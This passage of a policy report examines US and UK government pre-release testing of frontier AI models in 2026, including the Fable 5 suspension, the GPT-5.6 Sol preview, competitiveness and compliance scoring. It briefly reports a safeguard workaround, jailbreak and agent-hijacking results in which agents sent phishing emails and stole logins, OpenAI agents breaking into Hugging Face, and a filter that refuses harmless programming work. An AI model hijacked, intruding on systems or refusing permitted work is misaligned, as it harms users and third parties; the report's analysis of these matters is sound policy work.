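By June 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft were giving the US government early access, and Meta was the only holdout, according to a New York Times report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*. Outsiders still cannot calculate the delays in most cases because CAISI has not published when its tests began and ended.

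### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline for 18 days

Two American interventions in June 2026 alarmed the industry far more than any routine test. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave a few partners Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, on 30 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and customers got Fable 5 back the next day.

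The controls were prompted by a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, citing Politico, says Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with officials. The White House first tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, and imposed the controls when that failed.

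The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the finding was. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the workaround had unlocked Mythos 5's full hacking ability. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only routine defensive work, and that weaker, publicly available models could find the same flaws. According to thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and was the only outside expert known to have read the Amazon report, said that it should never have led to export controls. Her account makes Anthropic's version more credible, although the government may have had unpublished evidence.

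Government testing did not cause the suspension. The government imposed the controls because of a private company's finding after release, using a power unrelated to voluntary testing. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government and UK AISI had tested the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna in Limited Preview* (2026) reports that the company had strengthened the model's guardrails in response to the government's comments.

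But testing did not protect Anthropic from intervention either. Officials acted three days after the launch, despite weeks of cooperation that a developer might hope would make them slower to intervene. Sources told Fox Business that the government had called the release the first test case for the June 2026 order, although officials had until 1 August to design the order's framework.

Testing probably helped end the suspension. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that CAISI examined both the original and the new safeguards as part of the talks. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers judged both sets extraordinarily strong. Officials would have had less to rely on in deciding whether to restore the model if no testers had already known it.

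The delay formula leaves out the cost of withdrawing a product that customers already use. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to consider disabling or rerouting systems that depended on the two models until they confirmed that access was lawful. A company that had built a service on Fable 5 would probably have preferred an 18-day wait before launch to an 18-day interruption three days after it.

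Fable 5 also came back with a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. If Moussouris is right about the original finding, programmers are putting up with more refusals for very little extra security.

### Why GPT-5.6 Sol began with a limited preview

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June but limited access to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* reports that there were about 20. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* reports that the White House's cyber and science offices requested this limit, and that Commerce Secretary Lutnick pressed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to get other agencies' agreement first. A source told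 Axios that officials had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, according to thezvi's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*.

Early access played a more direct role here than with Fable 5. OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the model's abilities before launch, which gave them the chance to ask for a limit. No public account mentions a failed test. Still, a company could conclude from this case that showing the government less is safer.

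The Fable 5 case suggests why that might be a mistake, since a developer that surprised officials with a similar model could have had to withdraw it after release. OpenAI called the preview a "short-term step" and the best route to wider availability. But it objected to making such a process the long-term default, arguing that this would keep the best tools from users, businesses and defenders.

OpenAI planned a general release within weeks, so it expected a delay of weeks at most. Part of that delay may have been its own choice. In the same announcement, OpenAI also cited uncertainty about the model's hacking ability as a reason for a phased release, and it used the preview to measure how often its safeguards blocked legitimate work.

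### Delays that companies chose

Developers imposed longer delays on themselves in 2026. After Anthropic announced Mythos, the public waited about two months for Fable 5, the company's first public model of that class. About two months also passed between the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra and the arrival of its successor.

| Model | What happened | Who decided | Length | Part played by government testing |
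|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | No public release | Anthropic | About two months until Fable 5 | None known |
| Fable 5 | Withdrawn after release | US government, through export controls | 18 days | Did not prevent the suspension, probably helped to end it |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Limited preview | OpenAI, at the government's request | Weeks, as planned | Officials saw the model early |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Release cancelled | OpenAI | About two months until GPT-6.2 Astra | None known |

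After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI also began requiring its own alignment tests before staff could use a new model, and restricting use for a period after the tests. This can slow development itself, because OpenAI's engineers use its models in their work.

These cases weaken the claim that a delay of a few weeks must seriously harm a leading developer, because both companies accepted about two months when they thought a model was not ready. However, a delay is easier to bear when the company chooses it, because the company knows the reason, can weigh the drawbacks and can end the delay when it likes. Government influence probably also played some part in the caution, since OpenAI had seen by October what happened to Fable 5.

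Andrew Curran, a commentator quoted by thezvi, said that limits like those on GPT-5.6 Sol slow the release of models but not their training. If he is right, a company can recover some of the lost time, because its researchers can start on the next model while officials examine this one. The company still loses revenue and what it would have learned from users. Other businesses lose more, since a small firm that wants to build a product on the new model cannot begin until it has access.

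### Does uncertainty deter investment?

An example with invented numbers shows how uncertainty can delay a project that looks profitable. Suppose a model costs $100 million to build and will earn $150 million if the developer can release it, but there is a one-in-five chance that a new rule will block the release and leave the developer with no revenue. If the developer builds now, its expected profit is $20 million. If it waits to learn the rule and builds only if release is allowed, it avoids the risk of losing $100 million. Even if waiting cuts the profit from a release by $10 million, to $40 million, its expected profit is $32 million, so it should wait.

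If the developer would lose $30 million by waiting because rivals would take its customers, the expected profit from waiting falls to $16 million and it should build now. Strong competition therefore weakens the chilling effect for leading companies, which lose a great deal by pausing. A developer with a less urgent project, or an investor who can easily put the money elsewhere, has more reason to hold back.

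The events of June unsettled the industry. Companies wanted clearer rules but feared that pressing the White House for them could bring export controls, according to a Politico report relayed in Mail.ru's *Politico рассказало о тоске по Байдену в техногигантах США*. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that the government's actions amounted to an almost complete moratorium on new releases. That was true for a few weeks at best, since Fable 5 was back on 1 July, and GPT-6 Astra, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra followed before the end of the year, some of them at first only for selected customers.

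These releases are decent evidence against a large chilling effect on the leading developers in the short run. They are much weaker evidence about investment, because companies had probably committed the money for those models before June. Investors' decisions in 2026 will affect later models, and even then nobody can directly observe what developers would have built under other rules.

Developers did not know when officials would intervene, on what grounds or for how long. A test with a fixed length and published criteria would remove some of that uncertainty. Jacobs reports that industry executives expected matters to settle once the June 2026 order was fully in place. Anthropic wanted rules written into law and applied equally to all frontier developers. According to Huxiu, Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, proposed that government-accredited auditors check companies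 against their own safety frameworks, and that companies that pass get some protection from lawsuits. The framework that officials completed in August could have given developers more certainty, but the government shared it with few of them.

### Does a voluntary window become a licence?

Within a month, Sacks's prediction appeared to be coming true. On 2 June, Trump signed an order that ruled out licensing. By the end of the month, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) described GPT-5.6 as waiting for government approval. Lutnick also used the language of a licensing authority when he said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

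The order was probably not the cause, though. The Commerce Department used existing export controls, and the alarm over Mythos began weeks before the order. Officials could have done the same to Fable 5 without it. The order's bar on licensing did not restrain them because it does not affect agencies' existing powers. Critics who fear a licence would therefore gain more from limits on export controls than from ending voluntary testing. Sacks could answer that officials learn from early access which models to target, and the case of GPT-5.6 Sol partly supports him.

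Controls on technology can loosen over time. In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, so a student, Daniel Bernstein, needed a licence to publish his encryption program online. According to SAN, he sued, a federal judge ruled that code is speech, and in November 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to a list with far fewer restrictions. Regulators loosened the rules again before the appeal courts had settled the case. This is a single example and it began with a compulsory licence, so it shows only that licensing rules can be relaxed, and companies spent years under the restrictions first.

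The strongest evidence that the June 2026 order was tolerable is that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all praised it, even though they would bear much of any delay. Tech Times reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had broadly supported even the earlier draft, which had a 90-day window. If these companies had expected to lose most of their lead because of the scheme, they would have had good reason to oppose it, at least in private.

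Their praise is limited evidence. Companies have reason to be polite to a president who can restrict their products, and large developers can absorb costs that would hurt a smaller rival. The companies also supported a voluntary process without supporting everything officials did in June. OpenAI, for example, objected to its own preview. Anthropic promised wider early access on the day the government lifted its controls, when it had little room to promise less. The three companies probably preferred a known process, even one that took up to 30 days, to orders that could arrive without warning.

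Some people who are very worried about AI disliked the order for other reasons. In *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, thezvi reports that when it seemed Trump would not sign the order, Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, both thought its particular regime was likely to be worse than nothing. Opposition to this regime is therefore weak evidence that someone opposes testing in general.

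### What medical devices can teach

AI testing is too new for there to be good studies of its effect on innovation. Economists have studied medical devices for much longer, and two papers on them bear on the arguments above, although the comparison is indirect.

Ariel Dora Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, compared how long the FDA took to approve the first high-risk device of a new kind with how long it took to approve later devices of the same kind. The first device took 7.2 months (34 per cent) longer, which implies roughly 28 months rather than 21. Stern estimated that a delay of this length cost the equivalent of at least 7 per cent of the total expense of bringing such a device to market.

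Stern found that the novelty of the technology explained little of the pioneers' extra wait, and that approval was considerably quicker once the FDA had published objective guidelines for a type of device. Much of the extra wait therefore seems to have come from uncertainty about what evidence the regulator wanted. Small firms were also less likely to be pioneers, as one would expect if the wait hurt them more.

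This supports Sacks's claim that uncertainty burdens developers, but it also suggests that governments can reduce that burden without giving up testing. The American AI framework is poorly suited to doing so because its benchmark is classified and its rules are private, which prevents developers from reading the standard and preparing the right evidence.

In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Matthew Grennan and Robert Town (2020) studied what buyers gain from testing that delays a product, using the example of coronary stents, small tubes that hold open the arteries of the heart. The European Union required less clinical evidence before sale than the United States did, so European doctors had more stents to choose from and got them sooner, but knew less about how well each one worked. Grennan and Town used this difference to estimate a model of how doctors choose stents and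 how manufacturers decide which to sell.

A study of stents found that the American testing requirement came close to maximizing total benefit, and that Europe would have gained from more testing before sale. What testing revealed about quality justified a substantial delay, because doctors could otherwise learn which stents were good only by putting them into patients.

The comparison with AI has several weaknesses. Device testing is compulsory and can take years, while the June 2026 order allows 30 days at most. A stent does not change after a surgeon implants it, but a developer can update a model every week, so customers can get a fix without waiting for a new product. The benefit that Grennan and Town measured comes from telling buyers how well a product works. A government test for hacking ability measures something else, and buyers learn nothing from it when the results stay secret,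 though such testing may still protect the public from attacks.

However, the case for some testing could be stronger for AI than for stents. A bad stent harms the patient who receives it, but a model that helps criminals harms people who never bought it, and buyers have little reason to pay to protect strangers.

### Small developers

Testing takes up a larger share of a small company's staff than of a large one's. Suppose a test occupies two engineers for a month. A company with 2,000 engineers loses 0.1 per cent of that month's engineering work, and one with 20 engineers loses 10 per cent. A small company may also depend on a single product, so a 20-day delay could stop most of its income.

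The best answer to this concern is that most small developers will never reach the order's threshold for hacking ability. Under the delay formula, those that come near it can avoid delay only by giving access early, which requires knowing that their model will qualify. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic saw a draft of the framework. A small developer that did not might learn 10 days before its planned release that it needs a 30-day test, and so face a 20-day delay that a better-informed rival would avoid.

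Small companies that build on other developers' models face a different delay. Morrison Foerster advises them to check how early government access might affect their own schedules and to watch how officials choose trusted partners. During the GPT-5.6 preview, only about 20 organisations could start work with the new model. If large companies usually get the first places, the tiers that Ropes & Gray warned of would delay smaller competitors by several weeks with every release.

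Governments could reduce these burdens at fairly low cost without revealing the test tasks. They could pay for the computing power needed to test small developers' models, tell developers within a few days whether a model qualifies, and publish a rough unclassified guide to the threshold.

### Open-weight models

Developers who let anyone download their models have the most to lose from a bad test result. When CAISI or UK AISI finds that a closed model is good at hacking, its developer can add filters, restrict access to trusted customers or watch for misuse. The developer of an open-weight model cannot control copies on other people's computers, and users can retrain a copy to stop it refusing requests. The developer may have to choose between releasing a model that testers consider dangerous and withholding the weights. A chilling effect is therefore more plausible among open-weight developers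 than among closed ones.

Testing before release is more useful for a model that people can download, because nobody can switch it off or add a filter once thousands of people have copies. Anthropic, by contrast, could switch Fable 5 off within hours and bring it back with a new filter. A limited preview of a downloadable model is also riskier, because one careless partner could leak the whole model, although the developer could first let partners use it on the developer's computers.

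Delaying a model's release improves safety less when an equally capable model is already available to download. In tests after the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Holding back an American open-weight model of similar ability would make its users wait several weeks but barely hinder attackers. The case for a pre-release test is much stronger when an open-weight model has a dangerous capability that no freely available model yet has.

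## Competitiveness: companies, countries and adoption

A company is competitive if it can win and keep customers against its rivals. When officials call a country competitive in AI, they usually mean either that its companies build the best models, or that its businesses and public services get more out of AI than those elsewhere, whoever built it.

A company can lose customers without making its country less competitive. If OpenAI releases a model three weeks late and some of its customers move to Google, the United States is about as competitive as before. A country can also benefit from adopting AI developed elsewhere. Most of the models UK AISI tests belong to American companies, so Britain could become more productive by using them well, even if its own developers sold no more than before.

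A good model may still attract few users. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time, according to CAISI. It beat gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on seven of the eight benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that CAISI reported. Yet in its first month it had less than one-twentieth as many downloads from Hugging Face as gpt-oss had in its first month.

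### Does testing lead to adoption?

The ministers' economic argument is that testing makes buyers more confident, that confident buyers use more AI, and that wider use strengthens a country's own developers.

Brundage and colleagues argue for the first two links. They think weak outside scrutiny discourages organisations from using AI where mistakes would be serious, and that independent audits would lead to more confident investment and use. They point to consumer products, food and company accounts, where buyers already rely on outside checks. The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't show how many firms are holding back from AI for this reason.

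The claim that a lack of independent tests holds back AI adoption is plausible but unproven. Researchers could check it by surveying firms that don't use AI about their reasons, listing the lack of an independent test as one possible answer alongside cost, a shortage of skills and having no use for the technology. Evidence of this kind is hard to find. The polls on trust described earlier mostly measured what would reassure the public, not why firms don't use AI. A firm might find a test reassuring and still not adopt AI because it has no use for it.

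Download figures are some evidence that many people don't wait for government test results before using a model. By the time CAISI published its first assessment of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, which was unfavourable, their downloads had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. But download figures don't distinguish a student trying out a model from a company building a product on it, and a hospital or bank may well be more careful.

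Testing could also raise adoption without persuading the public. If an insurer's policies exclude damage caused by AI, a hospital may decide against a model even if its doctors like it. An audit that helped the insurer estimate the risk could remove that obstacle. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' outstanding requests about such exclusions, and to require audits when they buy AI for sensitive work in health and defence. This route looks more promising than winning over the public, because only a few specialists need to read the report. But the test would have to cover the risks the insurer worries about.

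In March 2025, OpenAI asked for protection from state AI laws in exchange for working voluntarily with the federal government on security risks, and suggested an easier path to government contracts as another incentive, according to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*. Both would make a developer more competitive whether or not customers trust a tested model.

The third link is weakest in Britain, where a bank that gains confidence in AI will probably buy an American model. It is stronger in the United States, where more use of AI mostly means more revenue for American developers, which helps pay for their next models. But even there, a buyer who becomes more confident in AI in general might choose a cheap Chinese model.

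### How far behind are Chinese and open models?

Critics of testing make the opposite argument to the ministers', saying that a developer that waits for a test loses ground to one that doesn't. But the developer that doesn't wait may also be American. In June 2026 Meta was reportedly the only leading American developer not giving the government early access, so it could have released a model while its competitors waited. That would have hurt the companies that volunteered, but it would not have helped China. A country loses ground only if a foreign rival is close enough to benefit from the wait.

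Estimates of how close the rivals are vary considerably. The table combines figures from CAISI (2026) and UK AISI for models released before GPT-6 Astra.

| Who measured | Model | Measure | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks in five fields, some of them private | About 8 months |
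| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | About 7 months |
| UK AISI | Open-weight models from January to September 2025 | Internal hacking evaluations | 6 to 10 months |

CAISI uses a method from school examinations, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, and converts the abilities into points. An extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task.

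DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time. To express the gap in months, CAISI looked for an American model with ability similar to DeepSeek's and found GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

The gap between the models varies widely by field, which a single lag figure doesn't show. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 solved all of them. On CAISI's hacking tasks, they scored 32 and 71 per cent, although CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a sample of the tasks. CAISI gives the five fields equal weight, but a buyer who cares only about mathematics would see almost no lag.

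CAISI's figure of eight months is a more credible measure of general ability than DeepSeek's figure of two, because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results. Some of those benchmarks are also private, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the questions. Neither figure is much help to a buyer with a particular use in mind.

The estimates also mix Chinese models with open-weight models, and these groups only partly overlap. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 belong to both, but gpt-oss is an American open-weight model. A delay to an American open-weight model could therefore help a Chinese competitor even if the best closed American models stayed far ahead.

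### Why a lead of months doesn't settle what weeks cost

A three-week test is short compared with a country's eight-month lead, but its effect on that lead depends mainly on whether the delays from successive tests add up.

If every American developer released each model three weeks late but trained the next one on the original schedule, an eight-month American lead in released models would shrink from about 35 weeks to about 32. It would stay there, because each later model would also be only three weeks late.

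If each delay also postpones work on the next model by three weeks, and developers release four models a year, they would fall 12 weeks further behind their original schedule every year. If Chinese developers keep up their pace, a 35-week lead would disappear in about three years, and a four-month lead in about a year and a half.

The first case is closer to what has happened so far, since companies have generally been able to keep training while officials examined a finished model. Delays could still add up if a company needs the revenue from one model to train the next, or if testing interrupts development.

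CAISI's figure also compares models that the public can use, so the measured lead shrinks if American companies hold back a finished model for testing, even though American engineers know as much as before. This will matter to officials who care about exports, but it may not matter to those who care about the technology available to their own armed forces or researchers.

A foreign rival gains exports from a delayed American release only if customers switch during the wait. If the next American model is three weeks late, a Brazilian company that wants the most capable model can use the previous American one, which on CAISI's general measure will usually be better than anything from China. A company that prefers DeepSeek for its price, or because it can run the model on its own computers, would probably have chosen DeepSeek anyway. The customers at risk are those nearly indifferent between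 the two countries' models, and nobody seems to know how many there are.

A delay can hurt one company much more than it hurts the country, because a company's lead over domestic rivals usually lasts only weeks. Executives therefore have good reason to worry about delays that would make little difference to competition between countries, and they also have a reason to describe their company's problem as a national one.

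A shrinking lead strengthens the case against delaying releases, because any delay uses up a larger share of the lead. But it can also make early government access to closed models more valuable. If criminals can download a model only four months after a closed model with similar hacking ability appears, banks and hospitals have less time to repair their systems.

### What CAISI's comparisons were used to argue

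Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the September 2025 assessment of DeepSeek to promote American AI. He said the report was "clear that American AI dominates" and showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

The results support a warning about the three DeepSeek models that CAISI tested. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure of the three complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were also, on average, 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. These risks are relevant to any company considering letting such an agent read its email.

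Lutnick's conclusion about foreign AI in general went much further than a test of one Chinese developer's models could support. CAISI had not tested any French or Canadian models, for example. Some of the findings also soon became outdated. In September 2025, an American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. By May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. In July, NIST reported that GLM-5.2 may be more robust against hijacking and jailbreaking than other open-weight Chinese models CAISI had evaluated.

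CAISI published these less flattering comparisons itself, which is decent evidence that it doesn't just produce findings to support whatever the commerce secretary wants to say. However, its choice of subjects can favour American companies even if every result is accurate. The AI Action Plan directed it to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and since June 2026 the White House has largely stopped it from publishing assessments of American ones. Buyers who rely on CAISI will therefore learn more about flaws in new Chinese models than in new American ones.

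American developers could benefit from this directly. In its March 2025 proposals, OpenAI suggested that close allies ban Chinese models that violate users' privacy and create security risks. A government considering such a ban would naturally turn to CAISI's reports. A joint finding with another country's testers would be more persuasive than one from CAISI alone, because the second country has less interest in promoting American products.

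### Does testing protect big companies?

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a partisan opinion column, argues that Anthropic wants the government to create what critics often call a "moat", a barrier that protects established companies from newcomers. As a precedent, it cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and, by the column's account, approved no new major carrier in 40 years. The column argues that audits are a fixed cost that a large company can absorb easily and a startup cannot, whereas product liability grows with what a product does. It also quotes David Sacks's claim that METR, a possible assessor, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

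The point about fixed costs is sound when developers pay for their own audits, as they do under the White House Accord. It applies less to CAISI and UK AISI because taxpayers fund the testing, although a small developer still has to assign engineers to help. The airline comparison is weaker because a voluntary tester cannot keep anyone out of the market. The column considers Meta the most exposed competitor, but it also says Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year, so Meta can easily afford audits. Meta has more to fear from rules that treat open-weight models as especially dangerous.

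Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, made a similar argument on 15 September 2026. Amodei had just called for a narrow exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that AI companies could coordinate a slower pace of development. Ferguson said that companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He stressed that this was his personal opinion. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes him as warning against an anti-competitive "moat". Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that the administration used that term for the companies' request in October.

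Ferguson objected to new regulation combined with permission to coordinate, though people have since cited him against outside scrutiny of AI in general. Voluntary government testing involves neither regulation nor permission to coordinate. It had been going on for about two years when, a month before his objection, he called competition among developers of language models "pretty ferocious". He said then that the biggest risks to competition were in chips, power and construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

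The large companies also disagreed with one another. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could discuss safety without an antitrust waiver. Several antitrust experts noted that the law already lets companies share information about cybersecurity. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

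The companies' sincerity matters less than it might seem. Transformer argued in 2025 that OpenAI's opposition to mandatory testing disproved the idea that companies had talked up the dangers of AI to protect themselves from competitors. But a rule can shut out newcomers even if its supporters honestly fear a catastrophe, and a cynical company can support a good rule.

Voluntary testing would protect large developers from smaller competitors if important customers bought only tested models and the testers accepted only large developers. Techzine's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI allow the government to test AI models* names five developers as CAISI's partners, and none of them is a small newcomer. With its budget, CAISI would struggle to test every developer that asked. A federal rule to buy only tested models would then favour CAISI's existing partners.

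Supporters can reply that a shared test makes it cheaper for new developers to enter the market. Suppose 20 banks each send a new developer a security questionnaire that costs it $50,000 to answer, or $1 million in total. If the banks instead accept one outside test that costs the developer $200,000, the developer saves $800,000. An established rival saves money too, but it can often rely on its reputation to win customers, so a credible test result is worth more to a little-known company.

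This is a good reason to open testing to small developers who want it, including those whose models fall below the threshold in the June 2026 order. Testing helps them only if the banks can see the result and trust the tester enough to drop their own questionnaires. If the result is secret, they have to pay for both the test and the work of answering the questionnaires.

### Accepting an ally's test

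The same reasoning applies between countries. In March 2025 Google asked the US government to promote "home government" testing, in which a developer works with its own government on narrow security tests and other countries accept the result. Google called this "test once, run everywhere". Trade officials call such an arrangement mutual recognition.

Suppose five countries each want three weeks to test a model before its release. If they test one after another, the developer waits 15 weeks. If they test at the same time, it waits three weeks but must support five teams. If four accept the fifth's result, it waits three weeks and supports one team. Small developers would gain most from sharing results this way, since they are the least able to support five teams.

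However, mutual recognition widens a market only if a missing test would otherwise keep a product out. Neither Britain nor the United States requires a government test before a developer sells a model, so accepting each other's results would save duplicated work without opening any new market. Recognition could do more where buyers demand a test, or in the European Union, where developers have binding duties. But an American test result on hacking and weapons would cover only some of what EU law requires. Google's proposal was also part of a wider campaign. In the same submission, the company asked the US government to discourage foreign governments from restricting American AI.

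A government that tests its own companies' exports has a reason to be lenient. Lutnick oversees CAISI and also promotes American AI abroad, so an ally might reasonably want to see the evidence behind CAISI's results before accepting them. The US government would be very unlikely to accept a Chinese government certificate for DeepSeek. Mutual recognition of test results would probably be limited to a group of allies that share their methods and let one another repeat some of the tests. Developers from countries without a capable tester would need another member of the group to test their models.

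Britain and the United States have already tried something less ambitious by testing a model together. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared after Moonshot AI had launched the model but before it was available to download. Each government could see how the other worked and did not have to take its results on trust. With an American model, joint testing would also spare the developer a second round of work, but both governments would need access at the same time. The White House's request that American agencies go first put simultaneous access in doubt for a few weeks in the autumn of 2026.

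## How to tell whether a scheme works

Arguments over trust, delay and competitiveness persist partly because people measure success differently. A minister may cite the number of companies taking part, while a critic cites a dangerous model that reached the public anyway. Both can be right, since a scheme can attract every leading developer and still prevent no harm.

### Four measures

Participation means how many developers let a government test their models, and which models they submit. The choice matters because a company could submit nine models and withhold its most capable one.

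Compliance is whether developers do what they promised. A company that promised very little can comply fully without changing anything.

Evaluators can also count the changes developers make because of tests, such as fixing a flaw or postponing a release. A fix does not count if the developer would have made it at about the same time anyway.

Governments care most about a scheme's effects on harm, trust and innovation, but these are the hardest things to measure. If governments test 20 models and none causes a disaster, a standard statistical calculation shows that the true chance of a disaster could still be as high as 14 per cent per model. Evaluators would therefore learn more from smaller, more common harms, such as confirmed cases of misuse. Trust is difficult to evaluate because it is hard to decide what to measure. Some American environmental programmes also had social aims, such as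 better relations between business and government. Borck, Coglianese and Nash (2011) say that the main challenges in evaluating these programmes include choosing a measure of such aims and working out whether the programme achieved them.

### Scoring the promises of 2023

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed check on whether companies kept the commitments they made from July 2023. It covers all 16 companies that eventually signed. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its AI systems. A company got a point for each question if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes.

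The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only in July 2024 and so had five months to act. Half of the companies got the point for letting outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their testing covered every type of risk named in the commitments.

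These scores measure disclosure, which can differ a good deal from conduct. Only one of the companies' commitments, on public reporting, required them to publish what they did. A company that protected its models well but kept the details secret to guard against theft would score zero for security. It could raise its score just by publishing an existing document.

The method can also be too generous. Companies averaged 92 per cent for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them got the points automatically because they made no models that produce either. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers also searched for actions since the start of 2023, so a company could get credit for something it did before it signed.

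Some of the scores are uncertain too. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 judgements, and the whole group then discussed the rest. Two people scoring by coin toss would agree on about half. The paper's text gives Palantir no points for protecting its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but the detailed table gives it all three. Counting those points raises the average for that commitment from 17 to 23 per cent and Palantir's total from 37 to 47 per cent.

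The part of the compliance score most relevant to government testing is whether a company shared non-public information with government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned this point, for signing the memoranda of August 2024. But a memorandum that permits access doesn't show that the government received any particular model, so this part of the score measures participation. By the same standard, Google and Microsoft would have earned the point in May 2026 by signing with CAISI, even if nobody had yet tested their models.

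Some companies had already given more favourable accounts of themselves. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for information beyond what a company made public. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws, but did not say that they covered its AI systems, so it got no point. The commitments did not specify what evidence would be enough, which left both companies room to argue. The researchers want future commitments to do so, and suggest that companies report after six months on what they have done.

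### The Seoul promises and early access

It is easy to check whether a company has published the safety framework it promised in the Seoul commitments of May 2024, but much harder to tell whether the framework restrains the company. Each company sets its own thresholds for intolerable risk, and Rost cites a comparison in which METR found no common threshold for a dangerous capability. A company with a very high threshold could keep its promise more easily than a cautious competitor.

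Companies can also revise their frameworks, so a company could improve its compliance by lowering its standards. When Anthropic changed its framework in May 2025, outside observers said it had weakened several commitments. Under the Seoul text, nobody was responsible for deciding whether the observers were right. An evaluator should therefore compare a company's conduct with the framework in force when it began developing a model, and record every later change.

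Judging disputes about early access also requires checking what each company promised. Meta's reported absence from early government testing in June 2026 is evidence of incomplete participation. But it did not breach the White House or Seoul commitments, both of which Meta signed, because neither required early access.

Anthropic's launch of Mythos 5.1 without prior access for UK AISI is harder to score. A strict evaluator would count it as a missed test under the Bletchley agreement. Anthropic could reply that the agreement was only a statement of intent, and that the White House had reportedly asked it to let American testers go first. An evaluator could record the missed test without deciding whether it broke a promise.

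In the United States, outsiders cannot start such a dispute, because they have no list of the models CAISI tested to compare with those the companies released.

### Rating the design of UK AISI

Rost instead assesses whether an institution is set up in a way that could work. He rates six arrangements for governing AI, including UK AISI, as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each of six requirements from political theory.

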